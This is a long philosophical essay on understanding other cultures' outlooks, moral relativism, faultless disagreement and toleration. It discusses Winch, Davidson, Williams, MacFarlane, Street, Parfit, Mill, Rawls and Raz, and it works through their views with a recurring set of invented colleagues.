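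In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), the British philosopher Peter Winch argued that a European who presses the contradiction in Zande beliefs about witchcraft has misunderstood what those beliefs are for. In his view, the Azande weren't trying to build a theory of witchcraft, so their beliefs shouldn't be judged as a failed one. Winch thought much the same about magical rites for crops, which we tend to see as an ineffective technique for growing more food. He suggested that they may also express an attitude to the fact that a harvest, and with it a family's life, can fail whatever anyone does. He compared this to Christian prayers that ask for something but accept that God may refuse.

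The danger he describes is common. Suppose Karl puts flowers on his grandmother's grave and a visitor tells him that the dead can't smell. The visitor is right, but Karl didn't bring the flowers for her to smell. Similarly, someone who calls Karl's clinic visits an inefficient way to transport a patient misunderstands their purpose.

Winch's argument is less convincing about the oracle. Azande consulted it partly to find out who was harming them, and then acted on the answer. If an innocent neighbour gets the blame, the practice has failed at something its users want from it, whatever else it expresses. In Lukes and Runciman's *Relativism* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes says that witchcraft beliefs survive partly because they shield people from evidence against them. He also reports that Winch later called it absurd to think that ways of life can never be criticised. So an outsider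 should find out what purpose or purposes a practice may have, and then ask how well it serves them and whom it hurts.

### Could an outlook be completely closed to us?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we couldn't even recognise an outlook that was wholly incomprehensible to us. His argument starts with someone who hears an unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter.

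1. To work out what a speaker means by a sentence, we need some idea of what she believes. To find out what she believes, we need to know what her sentences mean.
2. We can get started only by assuming that she is right, by our lights, about most plain matters. If she says the same thing whenever it starts to rain, we guess that it means "it's raining".
3. We can then identify disagreements, but only against this background of agreement. If we took her to be wrong about rain, rivers, food and everything else, we would have no reason to think we had translated her correctly.
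4. If we couldn't translate anything she said, we would have no good evidence that she was speaking a language or held an outlook at all.

Lukes gives a similar argument and lists some of what the two sides must share. Both must make assertions, have a notion of negation and usually avoid contradicting themselves, and some of their beliefs must be true under the same conditions.

Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson confuses what exists with what we can recognise. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine couldn't understand many of other adults' thoughts, but those thoughts would still exist. This is a good objection to Davidson's conclusion about every possible mind, but it matters less for human societies, because a child from any of them can grow up in any other and learn its language and values.

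Davidson's argument also leaves much room for disagreement about values. Two peoples could agree about rain, rivers and the number of goats in a field while one thinks an insult calls for a killing and the other doesn't. Lukes rejects relativism about truth and logic, but finds no overwhelmingly good reason to reject it about morality. Understanding still seems to require some agreement about values. To identify what Achilles lost as honour, we have to see him want it, grieve for it and resent the man who took it, and we recognise those reactions because we have them ourselves.

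### Imagining and asking

None of this shows how often people succeed in understanding someone else. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) reported 25 experiments on the usual advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They first described eight of their tests to 336 people online, and about 68% predicted that following the advice would improve accuracy.

In each experiment, the researchers told one group to imagine being the other person. A control group got no special instructions or was told to use whatever strategy seemed best. The first 15 experiments mostly used photographs or videos of strangers, and participants had to identify emotions or spot fake smiles and lies. In nine more, participants predicted what a partner or someone they had just met would think of things like films, jokes and household activities. The table gives the average number of correct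 answers in five of the comparisons.

| Test | Control group | Told to imagine being the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces, out of 24 | 18.9 | 17.4 |
| Fake smiles, out of 20 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Fake smiles, repeated | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| A partner's opinions, out of 21 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| A partner's opinions, repeated | 4.6 | 4.0 |

All but the last of these differences were statistically significant, but they were not all in the same direction. In pooled results from 1,103 people in the first 15 experiments, imagining lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among 825 people in the next nine, it made errors slightly larger on one measure and had no reliable effect on two others. In the final experiment, people who learned about the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined them did not.

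In a separate task, imagining did, as intended, make people less likely to assume that a character knew what they knew. But dropping your own view helps only if you replace it with something better. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by assuming that the spouse agreed with them on everything. Couples tend to be alike, so a husband who tries hard to imagine how his wife differs from him may abandon a correct guess.

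People also judge their own accuracy poorly. When predicting the views of partners and new acquaintances, participants greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right, whether or not they had tried to imagine the other person's view. A later review, *Through a Looking Glass, Darkly*, concludes that getting someone's perspective directly is the most widely effective method, and that people seem largely unable to tell when their method works. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman later found that hearing about the experiences of someone from another group can durably reduce prejudice against that group. They measured attitudes, though, which can improve without the listener's understanding becoming more accurate. Epley warns in *Be Mindwise* that merely imagining the other side's perspective in a conflict can push opponents further apart.

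These results do not refute Berlin, because participants followed a brief instruction and then predicted particular answers, whereas he had in mind years of reading a society's poems, laws and letters, which is much closer to asking people than to guessing. Someone could also predict all of Denise's answers without seeing why a title matters so much to her. But the experiments do give Berlin's readers a reason for caution, since feeling that you have entered another outlook is weak evidence that you have. To understand Denise, Karl should ask her, and she might tell him about the neighbours who stopped calling.

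### Comparing outlooks without neutral ground

Even if Karl and Denise now understand each other well, any standard they could use to rank their outlooks already belongs to one of them. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre accept that there is no neutral ground, but think people can still reason about such differences.

In "Explanation and Practical Reason", Taylor proposes looking at the change from one outlook to another. The change is a gain if it removes an error or a confusion, or if it takes account of something the person had overlooked. In his example, someone walks into a room, sees something astonishing, rubs his eyes and looks again carefully. He trusts the second look more because he knows he has just put himself in a better position to see, and he doesn't need an independent description of the room to check it against.

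In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre proposes a test for comparing traditions, by which he means long-running arguments about how to think and live. A tradition can eventually fail to solve problems that its own members consider serious. If a rival can solve those problems and explain why the first tradition was bound to fail, the first tradition's members have reason by their own standards to admit that the rival is better. Someone has to know both traditions well to notice this, and MacIntyre compares gaining that knowledge to learning a second language as thoroughly as a child learns a first.

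Suppose Denise takes the post, and colleagues who used to ignore her begin to laugh at her jokes. A year later the firm closes her division and they stop laughing. She had wanted a title so that she would never be dropped as her father was, but it did not protect her. She realises that she confused people's regard for her post with regard for her. By Taylor's test this realisation is a gain, and she can recognise the error by standards she held when she took the post.

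So far, though, she has learned only that a title gives little protection. She could respond by looking for a higher one or saving more money. To come to value duty, she has to notice something else, such as how many evenings her mother has spent alone. If her attention to rank kept her from noticing this, then noticing it now is also a gain.

For MacIntyre, it matters whether duty can solve a problem that status-seekers recognise as their own. Many of them want secure standing, which is hard to get from rank because other people can withdraw it and every rival's success threatens it. Someone who values duty can explain why the insecurity keeps returning and offer a kind of self-respect that depends mainly on meeting one's obligations. That should interest Denise, but not someone who enjoys the competition and doesn't mind losing, because the insecurity isn't a problem for that person.

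The reverse change can pass the same tests. Suppose Karl has always thought it vain to want recognition, so he never tells the directors what his team has achieved. He believes this modesty disadvantages only himself. Then he finds out that two of his staff have missed pay rises because the directors hadn't heard of their work. He owes them something, and his contempt for status has stopped him from providing it. If he comes to value recognition more, he is solving a problem that arises from his own sense of duty and that he couldn't have solved while he despised recognition.

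Suppose instead that Karl accepts the promotion, enjoys the attention and gradually stops visiting his father. He now calls his old devotion naive, but when Ruth asks what was mistaken about it, he can say only that he no longer feels it. He has not corrected an error, and he has stopped noticing that his father waits for him. This change looks like a loss, although it leads from duty to status as the other did. So Taylor and MacIntyre offer ways to judge particular changes, and neither test implies that duty ranks above status for everyone.

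A person's approval of a change may only be an effect of it, as with Paul's vampires. A recruit to a cult, for example, will say that he used to be blind. It helps to ask whether he could have recognised the supposed error before he joined, as Denise could have recognised hers, and whether his old outlook can explain the new one, for instance as the result of loneliness and three nights without sleep. Ruth may be a better judge of Karl's change than he is, because she knew him before and after and the directors haven't been flattering her. Sometimes each outlook explains the other's supposed errors equally well, and then neither test settles the matter.

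### Understanding, excusing and endorsing

People can understand a way of life without accepting it, though they often worry that they can't. Understanding a choice means seeing why it made sense to the person who made it. Excusing it means judging that the person did something wrong but isn't to blame, or is less to blame than they seemed. Endorsing it means agreeing that they chose well.

Suppose a Zande man's son falls ill, the oracle names a neighbour, and the man publicly accuses that neighbour. We can understand the accusation quite easily once we know how the oracle works. We may also partly excuse the man, because everyone he trusts believes in the oracle and, in a line from Evans-Pritchard that Lukes quotes, "it is the only world he knows". But we don't have to endorse the accusation, since the neighbour didn't make the boy ill.

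Suppose another man doesn't believe in the oracle but arranges a false result to ruin a rival. An outsider will probably understand him better than they understand the frightened father, because greed needs less explanation than a belief in witchcraft. Yet the man has no excuse. We can also excuse people without understanding them, as when a patient with a high fever shouts abuse at a nurse for reasons nobody can work out.

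To understand a person's choice, we need only see how his reasons seemed good to him. Whether to excuse him depends on what he could have known and done, and whether to endorse his choice depends on whether his reasons were good. Learning how things looked to him may give us evidence on both questions, including evidence against him. Berlin thought he could understand how someone with enough false beliefs might become a Nazi, but he still considered the Nazis wickedly wrong and thought that others had to fight them.

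Bernard Williams doubted there is much point in appraising societies so remote that we couldn't live as their members did. Homer's is a plausible example. But a reader who understands why Achilles felt disgraced at losing his prize may still object that the prize was a woman, Briseis, whose husband he had killed. The objection needn't come entirely from outside, because Homer gives Briseis a speech in which she mourns her husband and three brothers.

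## Are values true only for those who hold them?

If a reader of the Iliad objects that Achilles's prize was a captive woman, someone may answer that slavery was right for the Greeks. That answer could mean only that most Greeks accepted slavery. It could mean that "slavery is wrong" is true by our standards and false by theirs, with no further fact about who is correct. Or it could mean that we have no business condemning them.

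People's standards differ, but this doesn't show that values are true only for those who hold them. People also disagree about whether sons inherit witchcraft, and some of them are wrong. The demand that we stop judging other societies is a moral claim that needs its own argument.

### Relativism without tolerance

Williams (1972), in *Interlude*, attacks a popular form of relativism as "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". On this view, "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and what is right for a society is whatever helps it function. Its supporters conclude that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. But they mean "wrong" for every society, a sense that their own account rules out. A consistent relativist could say only that leaving the Ashanti of West Africa alone was right for the British because it helped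 British society to function, and Williams thinks it very doubtful that it did.

Societies also disagree about how to treat outsiders. If one society's standards require its members to stop human sacrifice wherever they find it, relativism implies that interfering is right by those standards.

Williams's example is the horror that Cortez's soldiers felt when they came upon the Aztecs' sacrificial temples. He argues that the objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico is itself a nonrelative moral judgement, and that it wouldn't settle what they should have done once there. A burglar who finds the owner of a house trying to murder somebody isn't obliged to stand by just because he is trespassing. Williams accepts that many people have interfered with other societies ignorantly, and often more brutally than anything they were trying to stop. Those are good reasons for restraint,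 but they don't depend on relativism.

### Can two people disagree without a mistake?

More recent relativists leave tolerance out of their theories. They want to explain how Helen and Denise could disagree about comfort and status when neither has made a mistake. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, sets out a short proof that this is impossible, which would apply to the two colleagues as follows:

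1. Helen believes that comfort matters more than status, and Denise believes that it doesn't.
2. If comfort does matter more, Denise's belief isn't true. If it doesn't, Helen's isn't.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

We could escape the conclusion by saying that Helen and Denise are each only reporting what she cares about. Both reports could be true, but then they aren't disagreeing. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares this to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John". He also recalls calling fish sticks delicious when he was ten. He now says they aren't, and it seems to him that he disagrees with his younger self, though he doesn't dispute that he liked them then.

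Kölbel accepts that Helen and Denise disagree, but he changes step 3. Philosophers already treat truth as relative to a possible world, so "Mars has two moons" is true in our world and false in an imaginary one where Mars has three. Kölbel makes truth relative to a person's perspective as well, which can include their standards. On his account, you make a mistake when you believe something that isn't true from your own perspective, so Helen and Denise may both be free of mistakes.

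One of MacFarlane's examples raises a problem for this solution. Suppose one person says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and another denies it at three. On some theories of tense, the first has accepted and the second has rejected the same proposition, which is true at two and false at three. They still don't disagree, because they were speaking about Joe at different times. If we check Helen's belief only against Helen's standard, and Denise's only against Denise's, they may not disagree either.

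For MacFarlane, a belief's accuracy depends on who assesses it. A belief that someone holds in world w is accurate, as assessed by a person with standard s, if its content is true at the pair (w, s).

| | Assessed by Helen's standard | Assessed by Denise's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Helen's belief that comfort matters more** | accurate | inaccurate |
| **Denise's belief that it doesn't** | inaccurate | accurate |

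Whichever standard we use, exactly one of the beliefs is accurate, so Helen and Denise disagree. But Helen must then regard Denise's belief as inaccurate, which makes it harder to see why the disagreement is faultless. Mark Richard and Paul Boghossian have objected that relativism can't account for faultless disagreement. Ferrari, in *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity*, thinks their objections really target parity, roughly the idea that the other person's opinion is as good as one's own. That seems right, because Helen can say that Denise formed her belief properly but not that it is as accurate as her own.

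In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, Wright (2021) rejects both the relativist account and one he had previously defended. He now looks for a solution in alethic pluralism, the view that truth consists in different things in different subject matters.

*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) raises another problem for relativism. Ordinary disagreement sometimes obliges people to revise their beliefs, as when two people add up the same bill and get different totals. Disagreement as the relativist describes it never does, so it may not be disagreement at all. MacFarlane suggests that the purpose of such arguments is to bring people's standards closer together. Arguing tends to do this because people find controversy uncomfortable, and shared standards are often useful. This is plausible for two colleagues who have to furnish one office. But while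 it gives Helen a motive to change Denise's mind, it gives her no reason to think that Denise might be right.

### Comfort, status and cruelty

If Helen's claim is only about what should come first in her own life, Denise can agree with it. If it is about everybody's life, we can still explain why neither colleague seems mistaken without making truth relative. For example, comfort and status might be on a par, in which case Helen's general claim would be false for everyone, though she could still permissibly prefer comfort. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used apparent cases of faultless disagreement as evidence both for and against relativism.

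The belief that cruelty is fine is a harder test for relativism. Suppose a manager named Victor enjoys humiliating trainees and sees nothing wrong with it. Under relativism, Karl can still condemn cruelty and call Victor's belief false. He can even say that cruelty would be wrong in a world where everyone, including him, enjoyed it, because he judges that world by the standard he has now. But relativism also implies that Victor's belief is just as accurate by Victor's standard, and that no fact independent of people's standards favours Karl.

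Kölbel thinks people can disagree without either being mistaken, but only on some subjects. Two people who disagree about whether there are 25 chairs in a room can't both be right, but two who disagree about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious can. He explains that someone who calls a food delicious should normally be motivated to eat it, and people's constitutions differ, so it would be crazy to require them all to agree. How much an evening's rest is worth to Helen likewise depends on how tired she gets. But what is wrong with humiliating a trainee seems to depend on what happens to the trainee, whoever is judging, which is a good reason to think that people who disagree about cruelty can't both be right.

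The reason comes from thinking about cruelty, though, not from a theory of meaning. MacFarlane presents his theory as a description of how people use certain words, and that description could be correct without settling whether Karl's standard is better than Victor's.

### Outlooks nobody could adopt

Williams later defended a limited relativism of his own. In *The truth in relativism*, from the 1970s, he claims that there is truth in relativism about ethics, but makes no such claim about other subjects. He distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real if a group of people could adopt the other outlook without losing their grip on reality, and could make sense of the change afterwards. Otherwise, it is notional. Frank can't become a Homeric warrior, because Achilles's society no longer exists, and he would be play-acting if he tried.

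Williams thinks words like "right" and "wrong" lose their point in notional confrontations, because judgements using them have little to do with anything we need to decide. He calls this the relativism of distance. He later made clear that the distance has to be historical, so all confrontations between present-day cultures count as real.

Fricker (2020), in *A Humanistic Discipline*, agrees that relativism shouldn't apply to present-day cultures but argues that Williams's test would apply it to some of them, because there are living cultures to which a group of us surely couldn't convert, and we still judge them. She thinks what matters is whether we can imagine an outlook's holders as partners in a conversation to work out how to live. If we can, judging their outlook has a point, but some past societies are too remote for that.

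Fricker's version fits Williams's examples better, but it isn't clear that Homer's society is too remote. Williams wrote a book arguing that modern readers can learn about shame from the ancient Greeks, which is at least close to a conversation about how to live. A judgement can also be pointless and true. Nobody can change how Achilles behaved, but he may still have wronged Briseis by enslaving her. Williams needs the stronger claim that such judgements have almost no content once they are unconnected to our own choices, and a reader who pities Briseis may well feel that this one has plenty.

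Under the relativism of distance, the four colleagues are still open to one another's criticism. Denise and Karl could each come to live as the other does, so their confrontation is real.

### More than one adequate morality

David Wong, a philosopher who works on Chinese and Western ethics, defends a relativism that does apply to living people. He grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he recalls that his European American friends also had duties to their families, but those duties weighed less on them. He argues in the book that no single morality is the true or most justified one. His main evidence is the hardest moral disagreements, such as those between traditions that put relationships and community first and traditions that put personal autonomy and rights first. He thinks relativism is part of the best explanation of why these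 disagreements persist.

Wong thinks there are limits on what counts as an adequate morality. He believes moralities developed because people need to cooperate and to keep their own motives in some order, and that a morality that does these jobs badly isn't adequate. According to a review of his earlier book *Natural Moralities* (2006), the limits come from human nature as well as from morality's functions, but they are too loose to single out one morality. One limit comes from self-interest. According to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wong thinks we can't count on pure altruism, so any adequate morality must require some fitting return of good for good. He also holds that no adequate morality lets one person torture another on a whim.

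Two moralities could both be adequate even if one expects a son to visit his sick father every day and the other accepts a taxi and an evening phone call. Karl might then be right by one morality and Helen by the other. A son who took everything his father gave him and returned nothing would probably fail by both.

Wong's limits may be too weak, because a society can cooperate efficiently by exploiting some of its members. He can answer that slaveholders take without giving a fitting return. But slaveholders may deal fairly with one another and cooperate well enough to stay in power, so a critic will ask why they must also give their slaves a fitting return. *Interlude* raises a similar difficulty about what it means for a society to function or survive. If a society is partly defined by its values, it can't, by definition, survive without them. If it consists of certain people and their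 descendants, it can usually survive a good deal of change. Williams mentions Welsh nationalists who suggest that forgetting the Welsh language would literally kill people.

The disagreement he cites could also have explanations other than relativism. If several ways of weighing family duty against personal freedom are permissible for everyone, thoughtful people could keep disagreeing about them for centuries even if relativism is false.

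### Coherent people with terrible values

The American philosopher Sharon Street holds the more radical view that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the facts. People can be wrong about what their values imply, so thinking that something is valuable doesn't make it so. But on her view, no standard independent of everyone's values could show that a fully coherent set of values is mistaken.

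Williams held a related view about reasons. Fricker retells his example of Owen Wingrave, a pacifist character in a Benjamin Britten opera. Owen's military family wants him to join the army for the sake of the family's honour. Williams concludes that if Owen has his facts right, reasons well and has imagined the alternatives fully, he doesn't have sufficient reason to enlist, and his grandfather is bluffing if he insists otherwise.

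This is an attractive thing to say about Owen, but Street admits that the same reasoning applies to people with much worse values. One of her examples is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. His values are perfectly consistent, so on her view he makes no mistake. MacFarlane's kind of relativism would let Karl assess Caligula by Karl's own standard. Street, however, holds that Caligula's values determine what Caligula has reason to do, so Karl would have to admit that Caligula may have no reason to stop, even though Karl has excellent reasons to stop him.

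Derek Parfit replied that some concerns are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other concerns. His best-known example is a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he "never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday". *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the passage. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though he has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thinks he is irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

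Street defends this man by asking what he would be like. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes the two possibilities she considers. If his indifference ends at midnight on Monday, he will spend Tuesday trying to undo his own plans, as if a different person had taken over his body. If it lasts through Tuesday, he may be as calm as a monk walking on hot coals. In that case he hardly suffers in the usual sense, so his preference looks less foolish.

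Chappell objects that the calm man isn't the one Parfit had in mind, because pain feels different to him on Tuesdays. He offers the man a choice:

- intense suffering on Tuesday, while he wrongly believes it is Wednesday, so that it feels as bad as it would on any other day
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If the man chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems just as irrational as Parfit said.

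Chappell seems right about which man Parfit meant. But Street could accept Chappell's description and still deny that the man has made a mistake. Everyone who finds the choice irrational dreads pain on every day of the week, so their reaction may reflect only their own values.

Even if Parfit is right, his example has little bearing on status. The man draws an arbitrary line between Tuesday and other days. Denise draws no such line, as she would if she wanted recognition from everyone except people born in March. The example has more bearing on comfort. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought we can see that a person has a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not they care about it now, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. He thought we can also have reasons to prevent other people's agony. If so, Caligula has a reason to stop, and Omar has a reason to help his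 mother if she is in agony, even if neither of them cares.

### Would everyone agree in the end?

If such truths are as plain as arithmetic, it is strange that Kant and Bentham disagreed deeply about what people ought to do, since neither was ignorant or confused. Parfit replied that he would expect people to have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

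Parfit had some evidence for this. In his London Review of Books review of *On What Matters*, Allan Gibbard reports that Parfit found Kant and Sidgwick to be "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. Parfit also thought non-religious ethics was still very young, so today's disputes may be like those in the early days of a science. But Kant and Sidgwick both grew up in Protestant Europe, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had started further apart.

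Nietzsche is a more awkward case, which Andrew Huddleston discusses in *Nietzsche and the hope of normative convergence*. Nietzsche despised the morality of pity and thought great suffering could be worth having. Parfit could say that something had distorted Nietzsche's judgement, but he would need independent evidence. Otherwise he would repeat Mill's mistake of disqualifying any judge who gave the wrong answer. Parfit also came to believe that several rival schools of thought about the nature of morality largely agreed. Laskowski (2018), in *Parfit, Derek. On What Matters. Vol. 3*, argues that Parfit gives no strong reason to think so.

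Wong, Street and Parfit would assess the four colleagues' weightings quite differently.

| | Comfort, appetite and status | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Wong** | Adequate moralities can weigh these differently if they meet basic human needs. | Every adequate morality requires some return of good for good, but not always the same amount. |
| **Street** | Each person's own values settle the weights, if they are coherent and the person has the facts right. | The same is true, so a coherent person might have no reason to help a parent. |
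| **Parfit** | Everyone has a reason to avoid agony, but many other comparisons are imprecise. | People can have reasons to spare others agony, whether or not they care about them. |

Better surveys alone couldn't decide between these views. If people came to agree as they learned more, Street could say that their shared evolutionary history had given them similar values. If they still disagreed, Parfit could say that conditions weren't yet ideal, or that the options were too close to rank precisely. Knowing why people changed their minds would be more informative. Suppose people from very different traditions gave up a value after hearing the same argument, even though their upbringing, interests and wish to fit in all favored keeping it. If none of their other values supported the change either, Parfit could explain it more easily than Street.

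Caligula would remain a problem, because he has no value that an argument could appeal to. In the comments on *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell says it is excessively sceptical to demand that we defend all our beliefs about what matters at once. We can test some of them against others, as we do with beliefs of any kind. But Caligula's beliefs would also pass this test. Chappell also answers that a set of beliefs has to match the facts, but Street denies that there are facts about what matters apart from people's values. The choice between Street's view and Parfit's may depend on whether it is harder to give up the belief that Caligula has a reason to stop or the belief that a person's reasons must connect with something that person cares about.

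## What does respect for other people's values require?

Judging that someone's values are mistaken doesn't give a person the right to act on that judgement. Even if Karl could prove that Denise cares too much about status, he wouldn't be entitled to take her acceptance letter out of her bag and tear it up. It can also be right to interfere with someone whose values are fine. Frank's employer may stop him from practising the trumpet at his desk, though nobody there objects to a love of music.

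Karl could respond to Denise in several ways short of tearing up the letter:

- Advice: he tells her something relevant and leaves the decision to her.
- Persuasion: he argues or pleads with her to change her mind.
- Refusal to assist: he declines to help her prepare for the new post.
- Coercion: he uses force or threats to take the decision away from her.

Coercion needs far more justification than the others, and most of the philosophical debate concerns when a state may use it.

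### Mill's experiments of living

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," though he thought it a good reason to argue with him or beg him to stop.

Someone can accept this principle and still believe that some lives are better than others. Mill thought it absurd to ignore what people had already learned about how to live, but he wanted them to try "different experiments of living" so that practice could show what each was worth. He accepted custom as some evidence of what works. However, he argued that the experience behind a custom may have been narrow or misread, and that a custom that suits most people may not suit an unusual person.

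He also argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and care more about how their lives turn out. A majority that makes rules about how people treat each other is at least judging its own interests, but when it makes rules about how Helen spends her evenings, it is guessing at her interests or enforcing its own tastes.

Research on affective forecasting weakens this argument a little, since people often misjudge how an outcome will affect their mood. But outsiders would have to judge this better, and the experiments by Eyal and colleagues give little reason to think people can do so merely by imagining someone else's point of view. This doesn't apply to outsiders with special knowledge, such as Helen's doctor, who probably knows more about her heart than she does.

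Mill has another argument that could hold even if outsiders always knew best. People who let others choose their lives for them don't exercise judgement, foresight or self-control, and he thought that developing these abilities was a large part of living well. But not everyone shares this ideal. A nun who has vowed obedience may think it places too much value on choosing for oneself.

Critics often object that hardly anything a person does affects only that person. Mill accepted that people who harm themselves usually hurt those close to them. He thought society could step in when someone broke a definite obligation or put others at definite risk. Nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A man who wastes his money and can't feed his children is to blame for failing them, and he would be equally to blame if he had invested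 the money prudently. Similarly, if Denise leaves her mother without care, people can blame her for that, but not for her ambition.

Mill thought people should be much more willing to tell each other their faults, and that they could avoid someone whose way of life they disliked, as long as they didn't make a show of it. He saw any loneliness that followed as a natural result of the avoided person's conduct, not a punishment. This distinction is hard to maintain in a small office. If eleven colleagues each decide separately not to have lunch with Denise, she eats alone just as she would if they had organised a boycott. Mill himself warned that social pressure can be harder to escape than the law.

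### Why careful people keep disagreeing

John Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, looked for a defence of toleration that the nun could accept as well. He asked how people with irreconcilable religious and philosophical outlooks could support the same democratic constitution. Part of his answer is what he called the burdens of judgement, the reasons why careful and sincere people go on disagreeing. They include the following:

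- The evidence may be complex and point both ways.
- People who agree about which considerations are relevant may disagree about how much weight each deserves.
- Concepts such as need and neglect are vague, so people have to use judgement in hard cases.
- People's whole experience of life affects how they weigh values, and their experiences differ.
- There may be strong considerations of different kinds on both sides, which makes it hard to reach an overall verdict.

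Denise remembers the neighbours who stopped calling, and Karl has no such memory. This could lead them to weigh status differently without either being selfish or careless.

According to *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism*, the list lets us see people who reject our deepest commitments as reasonable. The article reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that the list does this without relying on scepticism or value pluralism. So Karl can accept the burdens of judgement and still be sure he is right about duty. But Rawls thinks it would be unreasonable for Karl to use political power to repress other reasonable outlooks.

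Explaining why people disagree doesn't by itself give anyone a reason for restraint. Careful people disagree about speed limits, and the state still sets them. Rawls therefore also relies on the idea that reasonable people are prepared to offer one another fair terms of cooperation as equals. Karl can't fairly expect Denise to obey a law justified only by his ranking of duty above status.

One difficulty is that the burdens of judgement also affect questions of justice. Rawls accepts that they limit agreement in politics, and that a democracy has to settle many questions by voting. So why may a majority impose its view of fair taxation but not its view of a good life? A plausible answer is that people who live together need common rules about tax, but not a common view about comfort and status. This answer is less convincing when a state can't avoid taking sides, as when it decides what schools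 teach.

### May a state favour some lives?

In a dissertation on Rawls, Butcher argues that we can't decide which liberties deserve constitutional protection without asking what liberty is good for, and therefore what makes a life good. For example, a ban on Sunday worship and a ban on driving on the left both restrict liberty. The natural explanation for why the first is so much worse is that worship matters more in people's lives than which side of the road they drive on.

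In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argues that liberty matters because it lets people be autonomous, meaning that they shape their own lives through their choices. But he thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. Bullying, for example, is no better for being freely chosen. He concludes that a state has no reason to protect worthless options for their own sake and may encourage people to lead worthwhile lives. It must also leave many such lives open, because someone with only one decent option has little chance to shape their own life.

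This view is a form of perfectionism, which holds that a state may promote good ways of living. For example, Raz says it could honour artists, give grants or loans to people who start community centres, and tax a pastime such as hunting more heavily than others. He is much more cautious about criminal punishment, because prison deprives people of good options as well as bad ones.

Mill opposed taxing alcohol just to make people drink less. He thought such a tax differed from a ban only in degree, and was a ban for anyone who couldn't afford the higher price. But he accepted that governments need revenue, and thought they should first tax the things people can most easily do without, especially those that are harmful in excess. He approved of taxing alcohol up to the rate that raises the most money, provided the state needs it. He and Raz could support the same tax on gin up to that rate,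 and would disagree only about going higher.

Raz's view is most convincing when a state cannot avoid choosing. A council with one empty field must decide whether to make it a garden, a football pitch or a car park, and can hardly do so without some idea of what is worth doing. But people who never use a community centre have to help pay for the grants that fund it. Mill's worry about majorities also applies to the officials who award those grants. Their decisions are easiest to justify when every permissible weighting favours one option over another, but there may be few comparisons like that.

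### From pluralism to liberty

Some pluralists think their view of value leads directly to liberalism. Isaiah Berlin argued in a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that valuable aims conflict and nobody can achieve them all, so people must choose between them. He thought this was why they value the freedom to choose so highly. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), William Galston argues that if no single ranking of values is right for everyone, a state has no good justification for forcing one on people who live by another. George Crowder at first rejected the step from pluralism to liberalism but later defended it. He argues that pluralists should want a society with room for many values, and that people need independent judgement to choose well when values conflict.

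In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) writes that pluralism may imply that a society can contain very different but equally permissible moralities. This might justify keeping particular ideas of the good life out of public policy.

Berlin's argument has a gap, because a choice can be unavoidable without being valuable. A parent who can save only one of two children has to choose, but desperately wishes not to. Somebody must choose between values, but that does not mean each person should do so individually. A government or a council of elders could choose for everybody.

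Robert Talisse argues, against Galston, that a theory about which values exist doesn't tell us what a state may do. If several rankings are permissible, a government that imposes one of them isn't imposing a mistaken ranking. John Gray makes the related point that liberty is only one value among several, so if no ranking is right for everyone, neither is one that puts liberty above order, piety or solidarity. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray concludes that societies should aim for peaceful coexistence between different ways of life, and that some non-liberal regimes can achieve this.

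Crowder's appeal to diversity doesn't fully answer Gray. A strict religious state reduces the variety of lives within its borders, but it may add to the variety in the world. To object on behalf of the people who live there, Crowder needs to say that each of them is entitled to a choice. That is a claim about what we owe people, and a monist can make it too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defence of toleration needn't assume that there are several basic values. Pluralism undermines one common excuse for persecution, that there is only one good way to live, but someone can accept that there are other good ways and still persecute the people who follow them.

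### The monument and the opera

People who agree to leave one another alone may still disagree about how much help they owe each other. Scanlon describes a hungry man who wants help with his monument more than help with food. If stronger preferences made claims more urgent, he could get help before a neighbour who had been hungry for so long that she had stopped asking for much. Scanlon thinks such results conflict strongly with our intuitions. On an objective standard, the neighbour's claim is urgent because being properly fed is important, however little she asks for.

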